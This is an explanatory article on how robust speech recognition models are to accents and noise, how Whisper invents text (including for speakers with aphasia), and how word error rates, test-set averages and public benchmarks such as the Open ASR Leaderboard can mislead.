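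Wav2vec 2.0 large was the most robust to audio crafted to make each model mistranscribe a particular recording. Such audio raised its word error rate by 31 points, compared with 54 for Whisper and 69 for Parakeet.

Training on transcripts did not guarantee robustness either. Canary, a supervised Nvidia model that led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, had a word error rate of 3.2% on Spanish audiobooks and 208% on accented Spanish. A Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model had an error rate of about 16% on the same accented recordings. An error rate of 208% means Canary inserted more words than the speakers said, but Shah and colleagues don't report what those words were.

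### Testing the explanations

The models in these tables differ in at least five ways: pretraining audio, self-training, size, output method and transcripts. Results from some of the study's other models help separate the effects of these factors.

| Model | Parameters | Training audio | Accents | LibriSpeech with noise | Meetings, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 960 hours untranscribed, 960 transcribed | 23.0% | 17.4% | 62.6% |
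| Robust wav2vec 2.0 | 317 million | 63,000 hours untranscribed, 960 transcribed | 16.5% | 12.8% | 53.7% |
| HuBERT large | 317 million | 60,000 hours untranscribed, 960 transcribed | 16.2% | 11.1% | 53.1% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 680,000 hours transcribed | 10.8% | 8.3% | 35.7% |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 1.1 billion | 64,000 hours transcribed | 7.6% | 5.0% | 33.6% |

The two wav2vec 2.0 models are the same size and were fine-tuned on the same transcripts, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of pretraining audio. The model pretrained on more audio made over a quarter fewer errors on accents and noise. HuBERT large did about as well after pretraining only on audiobooks, which suggests that the amount of audio mattered more here than its variety, although HuBERT also has a different training task. ASR4REAL, in contrast, found that more audiobook pretraining did not help with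 accents. The two results are hard to reconcile because the ASR4REAL models used a language model built from audiobook text and transcribed different recordings.

**Self-training.** Shah and colleagues list self-training among the choices that seem to make models more robust. Their self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model had an error rate of 15.3% on accented speech, against 23.0% for the ordinary wav2vec 2.0 model, but it was also trained on 60,000 hours of audio instead of 960. It did only about one percentage point better on accents than HuBERT large and Robust wav2vec 2.0, which were trained on similar amounts of audio. Most of the apparent benefit of self-training therefore probably comes from the additional audio.

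**Model size.** The Whisper models share their training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. The error rate on accents falls from 22.1% with 39 million parameters to 10.8% with 244 million and 7.6% with 1.55 billion. However, HuBERT XL made more errors in noise than HuBERT large, despite having three times as many parameters. Size can't explain why the self-supervised models do worse than Whisper, because Whisper small has fewer parameters than wav2vec 2.0 large and makes less than half as many errors on accents.

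**Output method.** Nvidia trained CTC and transducer versions of Parakeet on 64,000 hours of transcribed speech. At 1.1 billion parameters, the CTC version had a higher error rate than the transducer version on accents (7.6% against 5.4%) but a lower one in meetings recorded with a distant microphone (33.6% against 37.5%). Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC models are less robust than other types to ordinary noise and accents. However, many of the CTC models they tested were self-supervised models fine-tuned on audiobooks, and Parakeet shows that a CTC model trained on more transcripts can be about as accurate as Whisper.

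Two Conformer models from the SpeechBrain toolkit had no self-supervised pretraining and apparently learned from LibriSpeech's transcribed audiobooks. Their error rates on accented speech were 22.9% and 21.8%, almost the same as for wav2vec 2.0 large, so supervised training on audiobooks did not make them any more robust to accents than the self-supervised model.

Meta's work on Omnilingual ASR provides more direct evidence. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned a self-supervised encoder with a billion parameters and a CTC output on different sets of transcribed speech. The first set was MMS-lab, which covers more than 1,000 languages but has a narrow range of audio, mostly religious recordings. The second combined MMS-lab with several other collections but left out the one used for testing. The third included all of the collections. The table shows character error rates, which count wrong letters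 instead of wrong words.

| Test collection | MMS-lab only | Varied, without the test collection | Varied, with the test collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 6.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| FLEURS (read sentences) | 35.7% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Common Voice | 43.4% | 33.5% | 19.6% |

Adding transcripts from other sources cut errors by 23% to 41%, even though the model's training had already included all the languages involved. The pretraining method, size and output stayed the same. The varied sets also contained more hours, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety, but the experiment still shows that better transcripts make a self-supervised model more robust.

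Shah and colleagues found that the amount of training data had only a minor influence on robustness. But they counted an hour of untranscribed audio the same as an hour of transcribed speech. They list HuBERT at 60,000 hours and Parakeet at 64,000, although only 960 of HuBERT's hours had transcripts.

Speech Robust Bench therefore does not show that self-supervision causes fragility. Showing that would require comparing two identical networks, one pretrained and one not, fine-tuned on the same large and varied set of transcripts. The closest evidence from earlier experiments favours pretraining. Aksënova and colleagues trained every model on the same 5,000 hours of transcribed speech and found that pretraining on YouTube audio reduced errors on all four test sets.

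### Misspellings and invented text

Models with similar error rates can make very different mistakes. A CTC model transcribes audio slice by slice, so its output stays close to the sound, and its errors tend to be misspelled or missing words. Whisper and similar models generate a transcript one piece at a time, based on both the audio and the text so far. Their words don't each have to match a stretch of sound, so these models can produce a sensible sentence that nobody said.

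Researchers call this hallucination, which *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) defines as fluent output with no connection in sound or meaning to the recording. The paper points out that word error rate cannot distinguish such output from ordinary mishearing. For example, Whisper large-v3 transcribed the words "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." A CTC model might have written "ript oshun jumpper". Both transcripts have a word error rate of 100%, but a reader could work out the original only from the second.

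Whisper often invents the same phrases for different recordings. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tests it on recordings without speech and lists the phrases it produces most often. A typical one is "Thank you for watching", probably because Whisper was trained on online videos that end this way. A product could use the list to flag suspicious output.

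In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often different types of model invent text. They ran up to 1,000 recordings from each of several collections through the models and asked GPT-4o mini to compare each transcript with the reference. Their hallucination error rate is the percentage of recordings whose transcripts GPT-4o mini judged to contain invented text.

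| Model | Meetings, WER | Meetings, invented | Conversation, WER | Conversation, invented | Accents, WER | Accents, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT large | 44.4% | 29.5% | 21.3% | 2.4% | 23.4% | 7.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (XLSR-53) | 53.0% | 22.7% | 43.4% | 6.2% | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.4% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 7.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 63.7% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 23.5% | 19.2% | 21.4% |

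Atwany and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT invent less text relative to their total errors. This is weak evidence that they are safer, because the ratio also falls when a model makes more errors of other kinds. HuBERT has the lowest absolute rate of invented text on conversation, but Whisper's rate is much lower on meetings and accented speech.

The figures for the CTC models probably include a lot of garbled text as well as fluent inventions. GPT-4o mini classified all of HuBERT's transcripts of deliberately distorted audio as invented, although a CTC model without a language model seldom produces a fluent sentence unrelated to the sound. GPT-4o mini's labels matched a human judge's in 60% of cases. Two human judges agreed with each other in 71%, which suggests that people also find it hard to distinguish badly misrecognized speech from invented text.

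A larger model invents text less often. On the accented recordings, Whisper's smallest version did so in 50.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% for large-v3. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses a graded measure of how far a transcript's meaning departs from the reference, both in short passages and across the whole utterance, instead of a single yes-or-no judgement.

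### The aphasia audit

The best evidence about who is affected comes from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2025), Mei, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper and services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft and Rev AI on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it.

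All six services had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for the speakers with aphasia than for the others. Rev AI did best, with rates of 12% and 6%, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. Across the services, the error rate was 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech remains fluent, and 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe form. Whisper ranked third of the six on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia.

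Mei and colleagues found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. They confirmed it in 56 of 6,185 recordings, or 0.9%, but checked only 1,198 by hand, so the true rate could be higher. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56 cases, or 1.2% of their recordings, compared with 0.2% for the other speakers.

An example from earlier research shows why a rate near 1% matters. A speaker described falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something", and Whisper added that the person had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". The final version of the audit, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), cites a report that clinicians had used a tool built on Whisper to transcribe more than seven million doctor visits.

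Pauses seem to be an important trigger for invented text. In a statistical model that also accounted for age, education, background noise and other factors, each additional 10 percentage points of a recording without speech raised the odds of invented text by about 24%. Having aphasia multiplied the odds by about 4.5, so pauses explain only part of the difference between speakers with and without it. Louder background noise also increased the risk. When Mei and colleagues edited a subset of the recordings, for instance by adding silence, Whisper invented text in 85 cases for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the others. Silence can therefore also lead to invented text for people with ordinary speech, such as a caller who pauses to find an account number.

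The audit is a limited comparison of training methods because it included no plain wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser, and the companies don't publish enough about their services to show why only Whisper invented text. All the transcripts date from October 2023, so current versions may behave differently.

### Self-supervised encoders in recent systems

Newer systems combine self-supervised pretraining with transcripts that are not limited to audiobooks. One of them, Omnilingual ASR, uses a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with up to 7 billion parameters. Keren and colleagues attached two kinds of output to it, CTC and a Transformer decoder that generates text, and compared both with Whisper on languages that Whisper supports. The table shows average character error rates.

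| Test collection | Languages | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual, CTC | Omnilingual, text-generating decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 81 | 22.6% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Common Voice | 76 | 55.6% | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 8 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Whisper does very poorly on a group of languages, which worsens its averages, but Omnilingual with the text-generating decoder also beat it on 24 of the 34 most widely spoken languages in FLEURS. Whisper large-v3 was trained on about 5 million hours of imperfectly transcribed audio, roughly 40 times as much transcribed audio as Omnilingual, so pretraining seems to make up for scarce transcripts. Whisper was slightly better on the eight languages with plenty of transcribed audiobooks.

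The two Omnilingual columns don't isolate the effect of the decoder, because the researchers specified the language and alphabet only for the text-generating version. The CTC version had to infer both from the audio and often produced text in the wrong alphabet.

The advantage disappears in English. Srivastav and colleagues report that on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026, the best Omnilingual model had an average word error rate of 8.14%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3. Omnilingual did better across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, averaging 4.39% to Whisper's 4.81%. Its weaker English result may be partly because it covers more than 1,600 languages. When Nvidia extended its Canary model from 4 languages to 25, the English error rate rose from 6.50% to 7.15%.

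The same trade-off may have contributed to Omnilingual's poor results on accented English in GigaSpeechBench, where it made about two and a half times as many errors as Whisper, an older and smaller model. A company serving Scottish or Filipino customers would get worse transcripts from Omnilingual than from Whisper.

Omnilingual's results on noise are encouraging but limited. Keren and colleagues used a program to estimate how noisy each recording was, then grouped the recordings by noise level. The noisiest 1% had by far the highest error rates. In the next group, up to the noisiest 5%, the text-generating version had a character error rate of at most 10%, whether a language had many or few transcripts. But the test recordings came from the same collections as the training audio, so the model had been trained on similar microphones and background sounds. The researchers did not test it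 in unfamiliar noise. Character error rates are also usually lower than word error rates for the same transcript.

Commercial developers also use self-supervised pretraining. Google fine-tuned its pretrained Universal Speech Model on 90,000 hours of transcribed speech, and the model's error rate on CORAAL is about a fifth of the rate Chang and colleagues found for wav2vec 2.0. AssemblyAI's Universal-2, which also has a pretrained encoder, nearly matched Whisper on the non-native speakers McGuire tested. AssemblyAI's newer Universal 3 Pro had an English error rate of 6.21% on the March leaderboard, lower than Whisper large-v3's, but the leaderboard doesn't include how the company trained it.

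The 2020 and 2021 models are therefore a better guide to the effects of fine-tuning on one narrow kind of speech than to the limits of self-supervised pretraining. Even with about 65 times as much pretraining audio, wav2vec 2.0 made more than twice as many errors on accents as Parakeet CTC, because it had learned spelling only from audiobook readers, because it was smaller, or both. Many of these older versions are still free to download, and their names often include "960h", for the 960 hours of LibriSpeech transcripts. A team that starts from one of them should plan to fine-tune it on speech from its own users. A team buying a finished system will learn more by asking what transcribed speech the developer used than by asking whether the encoder is self-supervised.

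## How results across test sets can mislead

Developers usually summarise a recogniser's accuracy with a single figure, the word error rate, often averaged over several test sets. That figure depends on the model, but also on who speaks in the recordings, how the testers split the audio and standardise the text, and whether the reference transcripts are correct. A model may also have learned patterns specific to one test set, which lowers its error rate only on that set.

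### Averages and subgroup error

Suppose 90% of the words in a test come from speakers for whom a model has a word error rate of 5%, and 10% come from speakers for whom it has a rate of 35%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%, which doesn't show how poorly the model transcribes the second group. If the two rates change to 4% and 40%, the overall rate falls to 7.6% even though the second group's transcripts have become worse.

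Changing the mix of speakers in a test set can change the error rate, just as changing the model can. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that a recogniser built for children has a word error rate of 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% from age 12. If each age group contributed the same number of words, the overall rate would be about 14%. If 70% of the words came from the oldest group and 10% from each of the others, it would be 8.7%.

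Pooled WER divides all the errors by all the words, so people who talk more affect the result more. An average over test sets gives each set the same weight, whatever its size. Testers can also calculate an error rate for each speaker and report the median, or the rate among the worst tenth of speakers.

Suppose a test has ten callers, nine with an error rate of 5% and one with 35%. In the first version, each caller speaks 1,000 words. In the second, the tenth caller gives up after 200 words. For the average over test sets, the first nine callers form one set and the tenth forms another.

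| Measure | Everyone speaks 1,000 words | Tenth caller stops after 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled WER | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Average over the two sets | 20% | 20% |
| Median speaker | 5% | 5% |
| Worst tenth of speakers | 35% | 35% |

Pooled WER improves when the person with the worst transcripts hangs up, because fewer of that person's words are counted. The median across speakers, which Riviere and colleagues used in ASR4REAL, can hide far more, since a model could fail completely for 40% of speakers without changing it much. The WER of the worst tenth of speakers is useful when a company doesn't know its customers' accents, because it needs no accent labels. But it needs many speakers, since in a test with 24 people the worst tenth is two or three of them, and if the recordings are short, some may be there by chance.

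### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a result might change with a different sample of recordings. The usual method is the bootstrap. A program draws sentences at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has drawn as many as the test set contains. It calculates the WER on those sentences, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

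Resampling individual sentences treats them as independent, but sentences from one person share an accent, a voice and often a microphone. If the model does badly on one sentence, it will probably do badly on the speaker's others. A company that wants to know how the model will perform for new customers should therefore resample speakers, keeping all the sentences from each speaker drawn, and calculate the word error rate from those sentences.

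The difference can be large. Suppose there are $K$ speakers with $M$ sentences each, all of similar length. Speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and the sentences of one speaker vary around that speaker's own rate with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. The standard errors are then roughly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{sentences}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{KM}} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{speakers}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/M}{K}}$$

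Suppose ten speakers read 100 sentences each, with standard deviations of 6 points between speakers ($\sigma_b$) and 15 points between sentences from the same speaker ($\sigma_w$). The standard error is 0.51 points if the program resamples sentences and 1.96 if it resamples speakers, so the 95% interval around a result of 12% is about ± 1.0 points in the first case and ± 3.8 in the second. Recording more sentences from the same ten people barely helps, since the speaker-based interval can't shrink below about ± 3.7. A hundred people reading ten sentences each would narrow it to ± 1.5 with the same total of 1,000 sentences.

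To compare two models, the program should draw the same speakers for both and calculate the difference between the models for each draw. Some speakers are hard for every model, and using the same speakers removes most of that shared variation.

### Normalisation and segmentation

If the reference transcript reads "Um, we're at 23 Elm Road." and the model outputs "we are at twenty three elm road", a program that compares the raw text finds five substitutions and one insertion in six words, a WER of 100%. If the program first removes fillers and punctuation, lowercases the text, expands "we're" and converts number words to digits, the WER is zero. The difference is smaller in practice, although Radford and colleagues saw this kind of clean-up cut error rates by up to half.

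Each rule also removes something a customer might care about. After this normalisation, nobody can tell from the WER whether the model writes punctuation or keeps fillers. Rules can also be incomplete. The Open ASR Leaderboard's normaliser deletes fillers such as "uh", but apparently not repeated words or restarts. Its AMI transcripts include some of these, so a model that tidies "we we should" into "we should" gets an error for it. (Professional transcribers disagree about the same choices, as the six versions of CORAAL showed.)

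Testers also have to decide where to cut the audio. A cut in the wrong place can split a word, and very short segments probably inflated ASR4REAL's error rates on CORAAL. With long recordings, the recogniser usually has to cut the audio itself.

Srivastav and colleagues ranked systems separately on recordings of up to 30 seconds and on longer ones:

| System | Short recordings | Long recordings |
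|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 12.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

Canary-Qwen makes a quarter fewer errors than Whisper on short recordings but has no advantage on long ones. Length only partly explains this, because the recordings also differ in content. The long ones include CORAAL and more company earnings calls, while the short ones include audiobooks. Still, a company that transcribes hour-long meetings would choose a different system depending on whether it looked at the results for short or long recordings.

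### Wrong reference transcripts

A reference transcript can be wrong, so a model can be penalised for a correct transcription. In one VoxPopuli clip, a speaker at the European Parliament says "more than one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments".

Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, estimated how common such mistakes are in VoxPopuli's English test set. They ran four recognisers that transcribe speech sounds accurately and flagged each place where all four outputs differed from the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 likely mistakes, just over half of them substituted words. These affected 745 clips, or 40% of the total, and about 3% of all words. In the clips that people had also corrected by hand, 93% of the flagged mistakes were among the human corrections.

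Because the reference transcripts for this test contain mistakes, a perfect transcript of everything the speakers said would have a WER of about 3%. The best models in the study had rates of 5.4% to 5.8%, so a large part of their "errors" may be correct words. Any model with a rate below 3% must be repeating some of the mistakes in the reference transcripts.

### Speakers shared between training and test data

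If a person's voice is in both the training and the test recordings, a model can do well by remembering that voice. In *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, He and Beigi (2026) measured how much this matters in accent identification, using L2-ARCTIC, a dataset of 24 non-native speakers. When they split the recordings at random, DistilHuBERT, the compressed version of HuBERT, identified the speaker's first language correctly in 100% of test recordings. A random split would put almost every speaker in both the training and test sets. To identify Korean speakers, for example, a model that can tell the 24 voices apart needs to learn only which four are theirs, and nothing about Korean accents.

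He and Beigi then trained four more models, each time leaving one speaker of each first language out of the training data. Average accuracy fell to 81.4%. Individual models ranged from 79.3% to 86.8%, depending on which six speakers the researchers left out. That range is wider than an interval based on thousands of recordings would suggest.

Accuracy fell much further on new collections. He and Beigi reproduced a publicly available accent classifier that had been trained on a random split, and it scored 99.8% on L2-ARCTIC but 44.5% on recordings from other sources. Models trained only on those other sources correctly identified every comparable recording from them, but were right less than 17% of the time on L2-ARCTIC, about the same as guessing among six languages. The other sources contained very uneven numbers of each accent, so a model could do well there by learning which labels are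 common or which collection a recording comes from.

These experiments concern accent labels, not transcripts, and a recogniser can't get words right just by identifying the speaker. It can, however, adapt to a speaker's vowels and microphone, so shared speakers could lower its error rate too. Shared sentences, as in the accented recordings that Yang and colleagues used, could do the same. Measuring the effect requires testing recognisers, and one such test found little. In the version of VoxPopuli that most developers download, 40% of the test speakers are also in the training data. The models that Lebryk and colleagues suspected of fitting the benchmark repeated the benchmark's mistakes 22% of the time for those speakers and 26% for the others. Shared speakers therefore can't explain the repeated mistakes, although this comparison doesn't show whether they lower the ordinary WER.

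### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, launched the Open ASR Leaderboard in September 2023, and it has since become the most visible public ranking of recognisers. The leaderboard runs every system with published scripts and the same normaliser, which removes many of the differences between developers' own tests.

In the version that Srivastav and colleagues describe, the main English ranking averages eight public test sets. They contain about 170 hours of audio, and the average gives each set the same weight:

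| Test set | Hours | Type of speech |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 5.4 | Audiobooks |
| LibriSpeech other | 5.1 | Audiobooks |
| TED-LIUM | 3 | TED talks |
| VoxPopuli | 5 | Parliamentary speeches |
| AMI | 9 | Meetings |
| Earnings22 | 5 | Company earnings calls |
| SPGISpeech | 100 | Financial meetings |
| GigaSpeech | 40 | Audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube |

LibriSpeech makes up 6% of the audio but a quarter of the average across test sets, while an eight-point improvement on meetings improves that average by only one point. Pooling the errors instead would give SPGISpeech more than half the weight. Neither weighting resembles the mix of calls to a typical help desk.

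Because anyone can download public test sets, developers can train on them or choose the model version that does best on them. In May 2026, Hugging Face added 11 private sets from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, to its Open ASR Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) lists about 30 hours of American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian English, in six scripted sets and five conversational ones. The leaderboard publishes averages for scripted speech, conversation, US accents and non-US accents, but no separate result for each set, so that developers can't aim for a particular accent or supplier. As a result, a company with Australian customers can't look up the result for Australian English.

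The accent averages can mislead because three of the five US sets are conversations, compared with only two of the six non-US sets. A model with an error rate of 4% on scripted speech and 12% on conversation, whatever the accent, would average 8.8% on the US sets and 6.7% on the non-US sets. It would seem to work better for non-US accents. A small gap between the two averages could therefore hide worse performance on non-US accents.

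Developers may be able to gain an advantage on the private sets too. In a comment on the announcement, the speech researcher Wei Chu pointed out that the two suppliers also sell training data to companies that build recognisers. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these recordings, but accepts that similar ones could help a model. For this reason, the default ranking still uses only public sets, and users can choose to include the private ones.

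Bezzam announced the addition of Egyptian and Nigerian English to the Open ASR Leaderboard on 6 November 2026. A set of workplace recordings followed in December, which also tests how often exact values such as phone numbers are transcribed correctly (Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

In June 2026, Treble Technologies, which makes acoustic simulation software, and Hugging Face launched a leaderboard that ranks speech recognition models on far-field speech, meaning speech recorded at a distance from the microphone. It tests models in simulated rooms with different amounts of echo, background noise and competing speech, and keeps its test set hidden. According to *FFASR Leaderboard*, a page of notes on the project, word error rates in the noisiest far-field conditions are consistently several times higher than with a close microphone for the same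 speech.

In March 2026, the main leaderboard had 15 self-supervised entries, 14 of which used CTC. None ranked near the top in English. On the five other European languages, the CTC version of Omnilingual ASR had an average error rate of 5.84%, compared with 4.39% for the text-generating version, but ran about seven times as fast. According to Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, developers can also submit wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models with CTC outputs to the far-field ranking without extra setup.

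### Three tests for benchmark fitting

Lebryk and colleagues at Hume AI tested whether leading models had adapted to the public test sets. They used 11 open models, including Whisper and several speech models that contain large language models, but no plain wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, explains the three tests and gives examples. It was published jointly with Hugging Face.

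The first test uses mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. A model that follows the audio should usually not repeat these mistakes. One speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you", as VoxPopuli's transcripts routinely do. Six of the 11 models also left it out. Five did when the sentence was read in a synthetic copy of the same speaker's voice, one did with a synthetic copy of a voice from a 2026 parliamentary recording, and none did with a generic synthetic voice.

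Across all the flagged mistakes, those six models repeated the wrong reference 18% to 30% of the time, and the other five did so 2% to 9% of the time. The six also had the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli. The percentages depend on how the researchers find the mistakes. On a smaller set that people had corrected by hand, the six models repeated 38% to 52% of the mistakes, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

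In the second test, a program silences a number in the recording, along with a short margin on either side. A model that relies on the audio should leave a gap or guess wrongly. On LibriSpeech, the models that most often wrote the missing number anyway did so in 30% to 40% of cases.

Some numbers are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so Lebryk and colleagues also measured how much the remaining audio helped:

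$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_{\text{silent}})}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

Here $r$ is the missing number, $x$ is the recording with the number silenced, and $x_{\text{silent}}$ is the same recording with everything silenced. The model receives the surrounding words as text in both cases. A positive value means the sound of the rest of the recording made the right number more likely. For Cohere Transcribe, the value was 1.52 on the original recordings, 0.92 when a voice from a 2026 parliamentary recording read the same sentences, and 0.54 with a generic voice. For Whisper, it rose from 0.70 to 1.01 with the generic voice, so synthetic speech doesn't simply make the task harder. The effect was clear for only some of the models, which makes this test weaker evidence than the first.

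The third test uses words with two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's transcripts use "Mr" where LibriSpeech's use "Mister". LibriSpeech also uses both "anyone" and the older "any one". For each pair, the researchers calculate how often a model matches the reference for each spelling and take the lower of the two figures. A model that always uses one spelling gets 0%, and one that chooses at random gets no more than about 50%. Six models scored significantly above 50% for "Mr" and "Mister", and eight were above it for "anyone" and "any one". Some reached about 90%.

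Ayllon and colleagues, who reported an earlier version of these tests, regard switching spellings as a milder form of fitting. It doesn't make a transcript wrong, and part of it may have a legitimate explanation, since old-fashioned prose is a fair clue that a book uses "any one". Leaving out words that the speaker clearly said is harder to justify.

### Why fresh recordings weaken the effect

The models can usually recognise the right words, but whether they write them depends on the surrounding sound. The table shows how often each model repeated a wrong reference in four conditions: on the whole VoxPopuli clip, on only the part around the mistake, on the clip with eight seconds of ordinary conversation added at the end, and on European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended.

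| Model | Whole clip | Part around the mistake | Conversation added | 2026 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 12% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 18% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
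| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

Adding unrelated conversation removed most of the repeated mistakes for five of the six models, even though it can't make the earlier words clearer. Adding other VoxPopuli audio left the mistakes in place. The models seem to respond to the voices, microphones and room sound that mark a clip as part of VoxPopuli. A 2026 recording from the same parliament has fewer of these cues because it has new speakers and possibly new equipment.

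The fresh recordings don't remove the effect for every model. Phi-4's rate stayed the same, and the rates of four of the five less affected models rose, possibly because some mistakes on the new clips are ones any recogniser might make. Comparing the two groups is therefore more informative than looking at either group's rate alone. The six suspected models averaged 22% on VoxPopuli and the others 5%, but on the 2026 recordings the averages were about 15% and 11%, so most of the difference disappeared.

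Lebryk and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity. They compared a model's activity when a clip was followed by VoxPopuli audio with its activity when the clip was followed by other audio, and took the average difference as a direction. Removing that direction from a single layer eliminated about 90% of the repeated mistakes for Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. The models' error rates then rose against VoxPopuli's own transcripts but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones. This is strong evidence that, in these three models, the repeated mistakes are a learned response to VoxPopuli rather than a failure to recognize the words. The same change had no effect on Phi-4.

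Adding noise to a public test set doesn't reliably prevent the problem. White noise at 10 dB nearly eliminated the repeated mistakes for Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Higgs, but Cohere Transcribe, Granite and Phi-4 kept making them. Results on benchmarks that alter public recordings, such as Speech Robust Bench, may therefore still be affected by some of the fitting.

The study doesn't show how the models came to behave this way. VoxPopuli has a public training set, and training on it in the normal way would teach a model to leave out "Thank you". Memorising test clips or repeatedly selecting the version that scores best could also contribute. The most affected models appear to have trained on less audio than Whisper or Qwen3-ASR, so VoxPopuli may have made up a larger share of their training data. Most of the study's confidence intervals treat clips or sentences as independent, so they may be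 too narrow. Hume AI has an interest in the result because it runs a competing leaderboard, but it has published its code, so others can check the work.

The effect on the rankings is probably modest. If 3% of the words in VoxPopuli's references are wrong, a model that repeats 30% of those mistakes instead of 2% lowers its WER there by about 0.8 percentage points, and its average over eight test sets by 0.1 points. That is enough to change the order of the top two systems, which were 0.05 points apart in March 2026. It can't explain Cohere Transcribe's two-point lead over Whisper, unless similar fitting occurs on most of the other sets.

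### The case for public tests

It is harder to fit a model to private recordings, but outsiders have to trust the results because they can't listen to the audio, check the transcripts or repeat the scoring. Lebryk and colleagues could find the mistakes in VoxPopuli only because its audio and transcripts are public, and a private set might contain just as many. They argue for keeping public tests because such tests are transparent, repeatable, easy to run and familiar to researchers.

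Public tests can also be repaired. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has released corrected transcripts for VoxPopuli, and the Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that shows how often each model repeats errors in the reference transcripts and switches spelling. For new tests, Lebryk and colleagues recommend splitting training and test data by speaker or date instead of at random. A team can likewise test a finished model on recordings made after its training ended.

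## Deciding whether a model is fit for commercial use

A company can't decide whether to use a model from its word error rate (WER) alone, even if the rate was measured carefully, because WER treats every word as equally important. In 100 words of a phone call, a model with a WER of 10% might get ten words like "the" and "so" wrong, or all ten digits of an account number. The damage depends on which words are wrong, what the company does with the transcript and whether anyone notices the errors in time.

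### What an error costs

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Use | Typical serious error | Chance that a person catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable call archive | A search misses a relevant call | Low, but one missed call seldom matters |
| Live captions | A viewer misunderstands a sentence | High for viewers who can hear the speaker, low for those who can't |
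| Voice agent that acts on requests | The agent changes the wrong account | Low, unless the agent reads the details back |
| Medical notes | A wrong drug or dose enters a patient's record | Moderate if the clinician checks at once, low after that |

A searchable archive of calls can be useful despite a high error rate because people repeat important words. If errors are independent and a model gets "refund" right 80% of the time, a search has a 99% chance of finding a call in which the caller says it three times (1 − 0.2³). A caller's accent can make the model repeat the same mistake, so the chance is lower for some people.

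The viewers who depend most on captions are the least able to notice mistakes in them. Clinicians can correct their notes, but they often check them from memory and can easily miss plausible errors.

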